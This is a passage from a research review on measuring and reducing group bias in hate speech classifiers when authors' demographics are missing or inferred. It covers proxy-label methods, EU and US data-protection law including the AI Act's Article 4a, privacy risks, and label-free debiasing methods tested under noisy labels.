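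To isolate the effect of mixing the groups, the researchers gave every voter the average premium of their self-reported group and then compared the inferred groups. The difference between Black and white voters fell to $1.71, or 64% of the true figure. The two-group formula predicts about 60%, because 73.9% of the voters labelled Black and 86.1% of those labelled white were labelled correctly. With the voters' actual premiums, however, the difference between the inferred groups rose to $3.42, well above the true figure. Controlling for age, gender and local income, poverty and unemployment did not remove the overstatement.

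The likely reason is location, which affects both the inferred race and the premium. The inferred labels were less reliable in ZIP codes whose racial make-up differed most from the state's, and the remaining errors were correlated with premiums. The method slightly underestimated the differences for Hispanic and Asian voters, so an auditor couldn't have corrected the results for all the groups by assuming that it always exaggerates.

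Kurbucz got better results with a proxy less closely tied to the outcome. He inferred race from surnames alone for 464,700 registered voters in one North Carolina county and compared how often racial groups voted in November elections, controlling for precinct. The table gives the difference in turnout between each group and white voters, in standard deviations.

| Group | Self-reported race | Regression on probabilities | Most likely group |
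|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic | −0.551 | −0.520 | −0.454 |
| Asian | −0.525 | −0.524 | −0.428 |
| Black | −0.076 | −0.011 | −0.040 |

The probabilities nearly reproduced the two large gaps but almost completely missed the small one for Black voters. A national surname list doesn't match any one county exactly, and many Black and white Americans share surnames. This result is a bad sign for hate speech audits, where gaps for Black authors are a central concern.

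Kurbucz's other test on records about people used census income data, and its proxies for race included features such as occupation. Even the regression on probabilities gave estimates about seven times too large for two of the three combinations of groups he compared. Occupation predicts income directly, whatever a person's race, just as dialect may affect a classifier's score whatever the author's race. Using true labels to adjust the probabilities didn't help, because the probabilities were already accurate.

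An audit with wrong labels can also look more precise than one with good probabilities. In a simulation with 8,000 records and four groups, Kurbucz calculated 95% confidence intervals for a comparison between groups. With the full probabilities, the intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time. When he assigned each record to its most likely group, the intervals were 39% narrower but contained the true value only 1% of the time. Even rounding the probabilities to the nearest 0.2 lowered the rate from about 95% to 91%. More data would make the error harder to detect, because the intervals would narrow around the wrong value.

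### Which gaps are possible

An auditor who doesn't want to rely on these assumptions can calculate every gap consistent with the data. Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, consider an auditor with two separate datasets. One contains the proxies and the classifier's decisions, and the other, such as a census, contains the proxies and people's groups. They prove that even unlimited data of this kind can't determine the gap unless the proxies perfectly predict either the group or the outcomes, or the auditor makes further assumptions.

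Suppose that a share *a* of the authors in some area belongs to group A, that each wrote one harmless post, and that the classifier flags a share *f* of the posts. The auditor doesn't know which of the area's authors wrote the flagged posts, so group A's rate could be anywhere in this range:

max(0, a + f − 1) / a ≤ group A's rate ≤ min(a, f) / a

If 100 people each wrote one post and 30 of the posts were flagged, the possible flag rates for group A depend on its size. If 40 of the people are in group A, they could have written all of the flagged posts or none of them, so the group's rate could be anything from 0 to 75%. If 90 are in group A, the other 10 people could have written at most 10 of the flagged posts. Group A must then have written between 20 and 30 of them, so its rate is between 22% and 33%.

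To measure the gap, the auditor also needs areas where group B is the majority, because group B's rate in that second area could still be anything from 0 to 100%. Suppose group A makes up 90% of the 500 authors in one area and 10% of the 500 in another. If the classifier flags 30% of posts in the first area and 10% in the second, group A wrote between 100 and 200 of the 200 flagged posts. Its false positive rate is therefore between 0 and 40 percentage points higher than group B's. Without the information about areas, the gap could be anywhere from −40 to 40 points. The areas rule out a higher rate for group B, but they don't show whether the gap is large or zero.

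In Kallus and colleagues' tests, also on tabular data, the ranges for mortgage decisions were wide when the proxies were location and income. They were narrow for doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, where genetic data predicted race very well. With names as the proxy, the width would probably be somewhere in between. Even a wide range can prove that a gap exists if it excludes zero.

Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Internal Data*, calculated such ranges in 25,000 simulated cases. In their example, a bank knows its applicants' savings and occupations, and a census links occupation to ethnicity. The range always contained the true value, although most of the simulated pairs of datasets didn't quite match each other. The researchers also averaged all the possible gaps in each case. These averages were almost exactly right overall, but their errors in individual cases had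 a standard deviation of 15 points. The simulations used only three yes-or-no variables, and the amount of calculation grows exponentially as variables are added.

Prost, Awasthi and colleagues, in *Measuring Model Fairness under Noisy Covariates*, derive limits on the error in a case closer to content moderation. They want to compare how a toxicity classifier treats demographic groups when people discuss a particular topic, but a second classifier has to infer the topic. The limits depend on the topic classifier's accuracy and on how the true topic, the inferred topic and the toxicity decisions vary together. As when the group is inferred, accuracy alone doesn't determine the error in the measured gap between groups.

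### Correcting the gap with a few self-reports

An auditor who gets self-reports from a small sample of authors can find out how often the inferred labels are wrong and correct for it. When the errors are random, dividing the measured 7 points by 0.7 gives the true 10. But in the dialect example, the same correction makes the result worse. All of the A labels and 89% of the B labels are right, so the correction divides 20 points by 0.89, which gives 22.5.

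The solution is to measure the labels' errors separately for flagged and unflagged posts. Fabris, Esuli and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes*, do this with quantification, a family of methods that estimate what share of a set of people belongs to a group without having to decide who does. Their approach works because the false positive rate depends only on shares:

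FPR(A) = (A's share of flagged posts × overall flag rate) / A's share of all posts

where all the posts are harmless. One of the quantification methods they use corrects the number of inferred labels in each set of posts:

A's true share = (share labelled A − m) / (c − m)

Here *c* is the share of group A's members whom the proxy correctly labels A, and *m* is the share of group B's members whom it wrongly labels A. In the dialect example, the proxy labels 30 of the 120 people who wrote flagged posts as A, or 25%. The self-reports would show that *c* is 75% and *m* is zero for these people. Group A therefore wrote 0.25 / 0.75, or a third, of the flagged posts, which is 40 posts. The same calculation gives 160 for the unflagged posts. These counts give the correct false positive rate for group A, 40 out of 200.

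This works only if the sample includes enough flagged authors. A random sample of 100 authors would contain about 12 flagged ones, only four of them from group A, so the auditor should survey a larger share of the flagged authors than of the others.

Fabris and colleagues show that assigned labels and weighted averages are both simple forms of quantification. More advanced forms estimated differences in decision rates better than these did under five kinds of difficult conditions, such as a mismatch between the sample and the full data. Two of the methods estimated these differences well but were poor at guessing any individual's group, which reduces the risk that someone will misuse them to identify people. Fabris and colleagues didn't test differences in false positive rates, which also require reliable labels for whether each post is hateful.

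The correction is valid only if the proxy makes errors at the same rates in the sample as in the full dataset. For example, if flagged members of group A who use the dialect were less willing to answer a survey, the sample would understate the share of group A's flagged authors that the proxy correctly labels, and the corrected gap would be too large.

Some methods are designed to work without a labelled sample. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* describes one, BIRDiE, that uses surnames to correct the estimate. It assumes that surname is unrelated to the outcome once race, location and other recorded factors are known. This assumption is more plausible for surnames than for dialect, because a text classifier normally processes people's writing without their names. In Kurbucz's voter data, surnames explained only an extra 0.1% of the variation in turnout once race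 and precinct were known. Such methods would be more useful to platforms than to outside researchers, who seldom have authors' surnames.

### The objection that names do not carry gender or race

All these methods treat an inferred label as an imperfect measurement of a person's group. Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues (2024), in *Stop! In the Name of Flaws*, reject that premise for names. A name reflects the customs of a time and place and the choices of whoever gave it. Nicola and Andrea are usually boys' names in Italy and girls' names in Germany. Many Chinese names don't indicate gender once written in the Latin alphabet. Some people change their names, sometimes choosing a new one because it doesn't reveal their gender.

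The researchers also ask what a gender or race label is supposed to measure. It could be how people identify, how they were brought up, how they present themselves or how others see them, and these can differ. For example, a name may be a reasonable guide to how strangers perceive someone but a bad guide to how that person identifies.

They also object that nobody can know how often the inferences are wrong without asking people, and that an error rate from one population may not apply to another. They cite a study that compared inference tools with self-reports from nearly 20,000 authors of social science articles. Overall error rates ranged from 4.6% to 86% across tools. The race tools misclassified 55% to 75% of people who identified as Filipino, Black, or Middle Eastern or North African, but less than 10% of those who identified as white, Chinese or Korean. Gender tools with only two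 categories are wrong about almost every non-binary person.

Gautam and colleagues attribute to Saif Mohammad the view that the benefits of inferring gender can outweigh these errors. Mohammad inferred gender from names to study who publishes and gets cited in language research. Gautam and colleagues respond that the errors fall mostly on people who are already marginalised, and that fairness research has even less excuse than other work for accepting this.

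Defenders of inference can also say that an audit doesn't need to claim anything about any individual. A BISG probability describes how common a group is among people with a given surname and location, and quantification estimates only the group's total share. This answers much of the objection for groups in the census tables, but it doesn't help non-binary people or anyone else the tables have no category for, because there is no probability to average or correct.

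Huang and colleagues defend rough labels on the grounds that unequal treatment of any two sets of users is worth knowing about. They are right, but an auditor who relies on this defence should describe the groups accurately, for example as "authors whose photos Face++ classed as white". In the dialect example, the auditor can correctly say that the classifier flags people who write in this dialect 20 points more often, but not that it flags members of group A 20 points more often.

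Gautam and colleagues write that name-based results without matching self-reports "should not be taken seriously". The statistical evidence supports that advice, since an auditor needs self-reports to find out which method to trust. They also reject inferring real people's identities from names altogether, which rules out a method that could make estimates more precise when self-reports are scarce. With 200 self-reports from a random sample of the authors in the original example, the 95% margin of error on the 10-point gap would be about 13 points. Combining those answers with inferred labels for everyone else could reduce the margin if the labels' errors were similar among people who did and didn't answer.

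## Do privacy law and the risks to people rule out collection?

An auditor needs some people's own answers to tell which inferred labels to trust. In the European Union, the main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), prohibits processing many of those answers without a special reason. This rule helps explain why the companies in Andrus and colleagues' interviews rarely had race data. But it has exceptions, and in July 2026 the EU widened one for finding and correcting bias in AI systems.

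### Which attributes count as special category data

Article 9 of the GDPR generally prohibits processing special category data, and processing includes collecting, storing and analysing it. An annotated text of the new rule, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a*, lists the categories: health, sexual orientation and sex life, race and ethnic origin, religious and philosophical beliefs, political opinions, trade union membership, genetic data, and biometric data used to identify people. Information about a disability normally counts as health data.

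Sex and age are not on the Article 9 list. They are still personal data, so an organisation needs a lawful reason to record them and must tell people what it is doing, but it doesn't need an exception. An auditor in the EU can therefore compare false positive rates for men and women with much less legal difficulty than for Muslims and Christians.

Someone building a dataset could use one of four exceptions. Explicit consent is the most straightforward. It suits surveys, donated posts and commissioned texts, but nobody can realistically get it from the people who wrote a million old tweets.

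Article 9 also exempts data that people have "manifestly made public" about themselves. In a 2023 case between Meta and Germany's competition authority, the EU's Court of Justice held that this applies only if users have explicitly chosen, for example through their settings, to make the data available to an unlimited number of people. A Reddit user who displays their native country or sexual orientation as flair in an open forum has arguably done that, but someone who merely writes in a dialect has not.

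The exceptions for scientific research and for a "substantial public interest" each require a further EU or national law that allows the processing and sets safeguards. What researchers may do without consent therefore varies by country.

### Inferred labels

Article 9 also applies when an auditor infers labels instead of asking for them. In case C-184/20, decided in August 2022, the Court of Justice considered a Lithuanian rule that required online publication of the private interests of people in publicly funded posts, including their partners' names. The Court held that publishing a partner's name was processing special category data because it can reveal someone's sexual orientation. In the Meta case, it added that the prohibition applies even if the information is incorrect or the company wasn't trying to obtain it. In October 2024, it treated customers' orders from an online pharmacy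 as health data, even though some customers might have been buying for somebody else.

This reasoning applies closely to BISG. A record that gives a user an 80% probability of being Black is an estimate of an identifiable person's racial origin, and Article 9 would still cover it if the estimate were wrong. Article 9 must have some limit, because almost any surname is a clue to ethnic origin and ordinary customer lists can't all be special category data. But an estimate that an auditor calculates on purpose is probably well within that limit.

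The EU's AI Act bans systems that use biometric data to sort individual people by race, religion or sexual orientation, but the ban doesn't cover labelling lawfully acquired biometric datasets. It is unclear whether the ban or the exemption applies to running users' profile photos through face-analysis software for an audit.

### What Article 4a permits

The AI Act originally let only providers of high-risk systems process special category data to look for bias. A provider is, roughly, an organisation that develops a system and puts it on the market or into use. High-risk systems are those in areas the Act singles out, such as hiring and policing. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced that provision with a new Article 4a, which took effect on 27 July. Article 4a extends the permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, called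 deployers, and to providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models.

The organisations that gained this permission may use it only for biases that are likely to affect people's health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. For them and for providers of high-risk systems alike, the processing must be "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias. They must also comply with the GDPR and meet six conditions:

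- **No adequate substitute:** other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough to detect and correct the bias effectively.
- **Security:** the organisation technically limits reuse of the data and protects it with state-of-the-art measures, including pseudonymisation, which replaces names and other identifiers with codes.
- **Controlled access:** only authorised people with a duty of confidentiality can see the data, and the organisation documents their access.
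- **No sharing:** the organisation does not transmit or transfer the data to other parties or let them access it in any other way.
- **Deletion:** the organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
- **Records:** the organisation writes down why the processing was strictly necessary and why other data could not achieve the same purpose.

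Article 4a permits bias testing but "does not create any obligation" for the organisations that gained this permission. Providers of high-risk systems do have a duty to look for bias under another article, but it starts to apply only in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system.

### Applying it to a platform's hate speech classifier

The AI Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include ordinary content moderation, so a platform's hate speech classifier probably falls under the wider permission. The platform is the deployer, and also the provider if it built the classifier. Removing one group's harmless posts more often than another's plausibly harms freedom of expression and equal treatment, so the platform should be able to show that the bias is serious enough for the permission to apply.

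The platform would have more trouble showing strict necessity. It would have to explain why synthetic data, such as the HateCheck test suite, isn't sufficient. It could answer that rewriting sentences can show that an informal style raises the flag rate, but not the size of the gap between groups. A regulator might reply that the platform can correct the classifier's reaction to the style without knowing the gap. The article covers detecting bias as well as correcting it, which favours the platform, but its wording doesn't settle the point.

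The permission matters most to a platform that infers its labels, because a platform that asks its users for them can rely on explicit consent. But inferred labels can double or reverse the measured gap, and it is hard to argue that processing sensitive data is strictly necessary when the result may be wrong. The platform's case would be stronger if it had first checked the inferred labels against a small survey.

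Two of the conditions could also hinder a good audit. Platforms update their classifiers often, so a platform that deletes its labels after correcting one version has to obtain them again to test the next. The ban on access by "other parties" might rule out letting a university or consumer group hold the labels, which is one of the safer arrangements. The GDPR distinguishes contractors that process data on a company's behalf from independent third parties, but Article 4a doesn't specify which of them "other parties" refers to.

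### Applying it to a university's public corpus

Suppose a university wants to publish 10,000 posts with each author's self-reported religion, so that anyone can audit a classifier. Article 4a helps very little here, because publishing the labels gives everyone access to them and the university can't delete copies that others have downloaded. The university may not qualify for the permission anyway, because a corpus is not an AI system and the AI Act exempts systems that exist solely for scientific research.

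Under another GDPR exception, the release could be lawful if the authors explicitly consent to publication, though authors who later withdraw consent can't recall copies already distributed. The research exception is less promising. Germany's federal data protection act, for example, lets researchers process special category data without consent when the researchers' interests substantially outweigh those of the people concerned. But they may publish personal data only with consent, or where publication is indispensable for presenting research on contemporary history.

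Removing user names might not be enough to take a corpus of posts outside the GDPR. In September 2025, the Court of Justice held that pseudonymised data can fall outside the definition of personal data when the recipient has no reasonable means of identifying anyone. But a recipient who has the exact text of a post may be able to identify the person who wrote it with a web search.

It would be safer to publish the posts but keep the religion labels on the university's server. Outside researchers would submit their classifier's decisions, and the server would return only each group's false positive rate. The server would have to refuse some submissions, because someone who flagged only one harmless post could learn its author's religion by seeing which group's rate was above zero. The university would still need an exception to collect and hold the labels, but it would no longer have to justify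 publishing them.

### The dispute over Article 4a

Supporters argue that biased systems can harm people even when the law does not class those systems as high-risk. In recital 9, part of the regulation's preamble, the European Parliament and Council of the EU call bias detection and correction a substantial public interest because it protects people from discrimination. Their example is software that assesses applications for public permits or licences, where bias could keep certain groups from using public services. They add that bias can come from how a deployer uses a system as well as from how a provider builds it.

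The EU's data protection authorities agreed in principle. The *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026) comes from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions. It assessed the European Commission's original proposal of November 2025, which required only that the processing be "necessary". The authorities wanted a standard of strict necessity to apply to everyone, examples of systems that justified the extension, and a limit to cases where the likely harm was serious enough. They also found it unclear whether the proposal created a duty to look for bias.

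The legislators accepted much of this. The Council restored the strict necessity requirement in its negotiating text, as SCL's *Council of the EU agrees position to streamline rules on AI* reported, and it is in the final law. Recital 9 now gives an example, and the sentence about obligations answers the question about a duty. The law names the kinds of harm that count but doesn't state how serious they must be, so a company could still invoke a fairly minor effect on fundamental rights.

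Digital rights groups still opposed the change after these amendments. In *The AI Omnibus* (2026), European Digital Rights (EDRi) and partners including Amnesty International and Access Now call the exception "worrying". They fear it will make sensitive data a normal part of AI development, and they doubt that pseudonymisation is enough, because recent AI tools can re-identify people in pseudonymised data.

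Their most practical objection is that regulators would find it harder to notice if a company misused the data, because systems outside the high-risk list are exempt from most of the AI Act's requirements. The joint opinion partly answers this by saying that data protection authorities would supervise this processing under the GDPR. But those authorities would probably have to learn of an audit before they could inspect it, and the six conditions require a company to keep records but not to notify anyone.

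### The GDPR amendments still under negotiation

The EU is also considering changes to the GDPR, but the existing version still applies. The member states agreed on their negotiating position in the Council on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reported that the European Parliament expected to settle its own position in February, and Parliament and the Council can negotiate only after that. The date may slip because divisions within the Parliament's largest party group have interrupted its talks (Svenskt Näringsliv, *Digital Omnibus*).

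One proposed amendment would create an exception for special category data in AI development, but it wouldn't cover labels collected for an audit. In a document on the proposal, the Council of the EU describes the exception as applying only where an organisation does not aim to process such data but some remains anyway. A draft by the Council's presidency limits it to "incidental and residual" processing. The exception might cover scraped posts in which some people mention their religion, but not a religion column that a researcher added deliberately.

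The member states also rejected the Commission's proposal to narrow the definition of personal data. According to White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, data under that proposal need not count as personal merely because somebody could use it to identify a person. The change might have made it easier to share a corpus without names. The member states would keep the current definition and add new standards for pseudonymisation.

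Ireland's minister Thomas Byrne, whose country was chairing the talks, said the package would cut compliance costs and encourage innovation. But in *AI* (2026), the privacy organisation noyb objects to a provision that would presume companies have a legitimate interest in using personal data for AI, which it calls "digital expropriation". If that provision passes, companies could more easily justify using labels such as age and sex, but they would presumably still need an exception to Article 9 for race or religion.

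### Access to platform data

The EU's Digital Services Act can give researchers some of the data that public datasets lack. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must provide data to researchers whom a national regulator has vetted, if the research concerns systemic risks. These risks include harm to the rights to free expression and non-discrimination, so an audit of content moderation could qualify. Detailed rules for these requests took effect in October 2025.

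Vetted researchers could request removed posts and the classifier's decisions about them, which are missing from most hate speech datasets. They can't obtain group labels that the platform never recorded, and the platform may ask the regulator to change a request for data it doesn't have. Access to the posts also doesn't exempt researchers from legal limits on inferring users' race. It would be more promising to recruit users who agree to state their group, then request the moderation records for their accounts. This would miss people who decline to take part, but it could recover the removed posts of those who agree.

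### The United States

US rules come mostly from the states and from laws for particular industries. Federal credit rules, for example, generally bar lenders from asking applicants for their race but require them to record it for most mortgages, so researchers can test BISG on mortgage applications, while regulators have had to use it to estimate race for car loans. Andrus and Villeneuve (2022) point out in *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness* that in many fields the law prohibits companies from asking for the attribute but not from using it to check for discrimination, which pushes them towards inferring it.

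By the end of 2025, about twenty states had general privacy laws, most of which require consent for processing sensitive data such as race or religion. Maryland's law is stricter. It generally allows companies to collect such data only when strictly necessary to provide a product or service the customer requested, which may rule out collecting it for a fairness audit.

Federal pressure to measure gaps between groups has weakened. In April 2025, an executive order told agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against practices that look neutral but disadvantage one group (disparate impact). Companies may also prefer not to know whether their systems discriminate. Andrus and Villeneuve note that a company that finds discrimination without a plan to fix it may expose itself to legal liability.

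### Harms that legal compliance doesn't prevent

Even a lawful dataset can reach the wrong people, and someone whose sexual orientation leaks can't make it private again. The company holding the data may also share it. Andrus and Villeneuve cite Grindr, a dating app used mainly by gay and bisexual men, where far fewer users disclosed their HIV status after learning that the company had shared it with analytics firms.

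Removing names protects small groups the least. Suppose a corpus has 5,000 authors, 50 of whom belong to a minority religion. If it also records each author's age in six bands and location in ten regions, those 50 people are spread over 60 combinations of age and region, an average of less than one person each. A colleague who knows someone's religion, approximate age and region could probably find that person's row and all their writing in the corpus.

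Governments can also demand data from companies. Andrus and Villeneuve warn that this can lead to detention or deportation, and that leaving out the most dangerous attribute may not prevent this. For example, agencies may be able to infer someone's immigration status from their country of birth, language and contacts. In a corpus of heated political posts, labels for religion or ethnic origin could give a hostile government a list of critics from a particular minority.

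Organisations may also reuse data for purposes its subjects never agreed to. The US government built a tool called PATTERN in 2019 to estimate prisoners' risk of reoffending and guide their rehabilitation. In March 2020, officials began using it to decide who could leave federal prison for home confinement during the pandemic. Deleting labels after an audit, as Article 4a requires, limits this kind of reuse better than a promise in a privacy policy.

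Consent protects the people who give it, but not necessarily anyone else. If a few thousand volunteers state their religion, a company could train a model on their posts and use it to guess the religion of people who refused. Andrus and Villeneuve describe this as a dependency between one person's privacy and what similar people disclose. They also point out that disadvantaged communities have often endured intrusive data collection in the name of better services. People in these communities who expect more surveillance may write less freely or refuse to answer.

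A wrong label can also be hurtful to the person it describes. If the data leak, a straight man whom a model has labelled gay may face the same danger as a gay man. Self-reports avoid most of these errors.

Categories can also be wrong for a whole group. BISG can't distinguish Pacific Islanders from Asian Americans because the census figures it uses combine them, and a form that offers only two genders gives non-binary people no accurate answer. Andrus and Villeneuve note that some people's identities change over time or depend on context, so a label that was right when someone gave it may later be wrong. They recommend that the affected communities help decide what to collect and what counts as unfair treatment, and they suggest interviews and other small-scale research where categories fit badly. Interviews can show how moderation harms people, but they can't measure differences in false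 positive rates between groups.

### The harm of not measuring

Andrus and Villeneuve do not reject all collection of demographic data. They describe a common cycle in which a company releases a system, individual users expose its worst discrimination, and the company makes a hurried fix. Less obvious discrimination can continue unnoticed. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention asked for the race of everyone treated for symptoms, but many local and state records left it out, so the particular risks to Black, Indigenous and Latino people remained largely hidden until the data improved.

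In their joint opinion, the data protection authorities also argue that processing sensitive data puts the people in the dataset at risk, but uncorrected bias can harm everyone whose data the finished system later processes. Bias in a moderation classifier could harm millions of users, while an audit might involve data from a few thousand people.

This comparison supports collecting labels from a limited sample of users, but not from all of them. In the example of 1,000 harmless posts, the margin of error on the 10-point gap was about 6 points. Labels for about 4,000 authors would cut it to 3. A platform with 50 million users would gain little practical value from labelling the rest. The sampled authors could state their group voluntarily, and the platform could delete their answers after the audit.

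A limited sample works less well for small groups, so an accurate audit requires the most collection for the people whom a leak would expose most easily. If group A wrote only 1% of the posts, the platform would need labels for nearly 70,000 randomly chosen authors to reach the same margin of 3 points. It could ask community organisations to recruit more members of group A, but these volunteers may write differently from the rest of the group.

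## Does bias reduction reach the right people when labels are missing or inferred?

Most methods that train without group labels focus on the classifier's mistakes. A concentration of mistakes may point to a disadvantaged group or to posts that annotators labelled wrongly. Without group labels, developers can't easily tell which, and may not notice if the method makes things worse for the people they meant to help.

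### Tuning without group labels

Liu and colleagues used group labels to choose the settings for Just Train Twice. To measure how much this mattered, they chose the settings for average accuracy instead. They tested three methods this way on two image tasks, telling water birds from land birds and blond hair from dark hair. One of the methods, Learning from Failure, trains a deliberately biased model and gives more weight to the examples that are hard for that model. The table shows accuracy on the worst group.

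| Method | Birds: tuned for worst group | Birds: tuned for average | Hair: tuned for worst group | Hair: tuned for average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional value at risk | 75.9% | 62.0% | 64.4% | 36.1% |
| Learning from Failure | 78.0% | 44.1% | 77.2% | 24.4% |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 62.5% | 81.1% | 40.6% |

Ordinary training, tuned with group labels, scored 72.6% on birds and 47.2% on hair. Without those labels, all three methods scored lower than that. A small number of labels was enough to prevent this drop. Just Train Twice reached 86.9% on birds with 119 labelled validation images, though it fell to 76.0% with half as many.

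*Change is Hard* (2023) compared 20 methods on 12 datasets after removing group labels from the training and validation data. On Civil Comments, ordinary training scored 63.2% on the worst group, Just Train Twice 51.0% and Learning from Failure 42.2%. Among methods that gave the rarer toxic comments more weight without looking for groups, one scored 68.6% and another 59.3%.

The same study also provides the best evidence that developers can tune models without group labels. It recommends choosing the model with the best worst-class accuracy, which on this task is the lower of its accuracy on toxic comments and its accuracy on harmless ones. When the researchers used this rule to decide when to stop training, worst-group accuracy was on average 1.8 points below the best achievable with group labels, compared with 15.0 points below when they chose by overall accuracy. However, Just Train Twice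 scored its 51.0% under the worst-class rule, so choosing settings well doesn't make every method effective.

Worst-class accuracy also can't reveal a gap between groups within a class. In the example of 1,000 harmless posts, the classifier labels 88% of them correctly whether the gap is 10 points or zero. The rule probably works well on these benchmarks because their worst groups often belong to a class on which the model has low accuracy overall.

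Newer methods cope better with missing group labels. In *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) start with an ordinary model, find the directions in its internal representation along which its least confident answers vary most, and learn a small correction limited to those directions. The method uses no group labels for training or tuning, and it had the best worst-group accuracy on five of seven datasets. Its gain over ordinary training was 6.1 points on intensive-care records but only 0.9 on a registry of heart patients, where Just Train Twice fell well below ordinary training. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) reports that its method, which also needs no group labels, beats Just Train Twice even when Just Train Twice is tuned with group labels.

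The most recent test is by Jo, Kim and colleagues (October 2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*. Their method, POTER, gives more weight to training examples that resemble a reference set. On the bird images, it scored 90.9% on the worst group when the researchers used group labels to choose the reference set and settings, and 89.3% when they used group labels only for the final test. They note that the groups in this validation set are fairly balanced, which probably helped. A random sample of social media posts would contain few posts by members of a small minority.

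Most researchers still tune with some group labels. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) states that all the methods it compares depend on these labels to choose the final model. *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026) uses them for 3% of the Civil Comments validation data. The Civil Comments labels record only whom a comment mentions, so they are easier to get than labels describing its author.

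### Mislabelled posts mistaken for disadvantaged groups

In their survey of fairness with incomplete demographics, Wang and colleagues warn that the "least advantaged group" found without labels may consist mainly of misclassified examples rather than a disadvantaged community. This worry can be exaggerated on clean data. When Liu and colleagues replaced every bird image on their list of mistakes with a random image from the same group, worst-group accuracy fell only from 86.7% to 86.0%. The list was useful because of the groups it contained rather than the particular images.

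Just Train Twice works much less well when some training labels are wrong. Jo and colleagues cite results on the bird images after researchers flipped some of these labels at random. Worst-group accuracy was 84.6% with no flipped labels, 56.5% with 10% flipped, and 2.7% with 30% flipped. The method had added the mislabelled images to its list of mistakes, so it repeated them in the second round of training.

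The damage was milder on Civil Comments, where Jo and colleagues tested other methods. With 30% of labels flipped, Sagawa and colleagues' method fell from 69.0% to 50.1%, even though it had the true group labels. Automatic Feature Reweighting, which retrains a model's last layer with more weight on high-loss examples, fell only from 66.2% to 63.3%. Jo and colleagues attribute this smaller drop to tuning, which had led the method to weight examples almost equally. It therefore withstood the wrong labels largely because it no longer gave much extra weight to badly served examples, and most of its remaining benefit came from balancing toxic and harmless comments.

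Random label flips are a poor model of the errors in hate speech data, because annotators mislabel some dialects more often than others, mostly by marking harmless posts as offensive. Suppose a dataset has 100 friendly posts in one dialect, and annotators have marked 30 of them as offensive. A model that correctly classifies all 100 as harmless appears to make 30 mistakes. If the second round of training includes each of those 30 posts five times, the training data contains 150 copies labelled offensive and 70 posts labelled harmless, so the model learns that friendly posts in this dialect are usually offensive.

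Jo and colleagues came closer to this situation by flipping labels only in the smallest groups. As the share of flipped labels in those groups rose from 10% to 60%, a rival method that corrects wrong labels to match similar examples fell from 88.1% to 7.5% on the bird images. POTER fell only from 90.0% to 78.3%, but it had a correctly labelled reference set. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) also found that a small, carefully labelled set lets a method give mislabelled minority examples almost no weight. In a hate speech dataset, however, the same annotators usually label the training and validation posts, so both sets contain the same mistakes.

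### Automated debiasing of toxic language detection

In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) tested whether bias reduction helps Black authors as well as posts in African American English. They trained the language model RoBERTa on about 86,000 tweets from Founta and colleagues' dataset and tried two approaches.

One approach targets a known bias. It combines the main model during training with a simple model that sees only each tweet's inferred dialect, so that the main model is less likely to learn the link between dialect and toxicity, and then discards the simple model. The other approach needs no information about groups and trains on only a third of the tweets. One filter, AFLite, drops tweets that simple classifiers easily get right. Another sorts tweets into easy, ambiguous and hard ones by how confident a model was in the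 annotators' label during training.

The researchers measured false positives on test tweets in African American English. They also ran the classifiers on 12,000 of the tweets that Sap and colleagues had used from survey participants who had stated their race.

| Training data or method | False positive rate, African American English | Flagged: African American authors | Flagged: white authors | Racial gap |
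|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tweets, ordinary training | 16.8% | 12.6% | 7.2% | 5.4 points |
| Combined with dialect model | 16.1% | 12.6% | 7.5% | 5.1 points |
| Random third | 16.7% | 13.2% | 8.3% | 5.0 points |
| AFLite third | 16.8% | 11.6% | 7.3% | 4.3 points |
| Hard third | 13.7% | 11.7% | 6.4% | 5.3 points |
| Easy third | 19.5% | 16.3% | 8.5% | 7.8 points |
| All tweets, some relabelled | 12.7% | 10.6% | 6.9% | 3.7 points |

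Measured by inferred dialect, training on the hard tweets looked like the best automatic method, but it left the gap by authors' own race almost unchanged. AFLite did the reverse. A developer with only dialect labels would have chosen to train on the hard tweets and reported progress that barely reached Black authors as a group.

The last row shows the effect of correcting labels. The researchers used GPT-3 to translate tweets from African American English into white-aligned English. If annotators had labeled the original toxic but a classifier labeled the translation non-toxic, they changed the original's label to non-toxic. This changed the labels of 954 of the 8,260 toxic tweets in the dialect, and it reduced both the false positive rate and the racial gap more than any of the automatic methods.

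About 9% of the survey participants were African American, so the sample may have contained only about 1,100 of their tweets, and one-point differences between methods could be due to chance. Nobody had labelled those tweets for toxicity, so the gap shows how often tweets were flagged, not how often they were flagged wrongly. The three researchers who checked 50 of the relabelled tweets agreed with 84% of the changes on average. They advise against using GPT-3's translations in practice and recommend recruiting annotators who speak the dialect. Still, the result fits the evidence on wrong labels, because a method that treats the annotators' labels as the truth can't correct a bias that the annotators introduced.

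### Training on inferred labels

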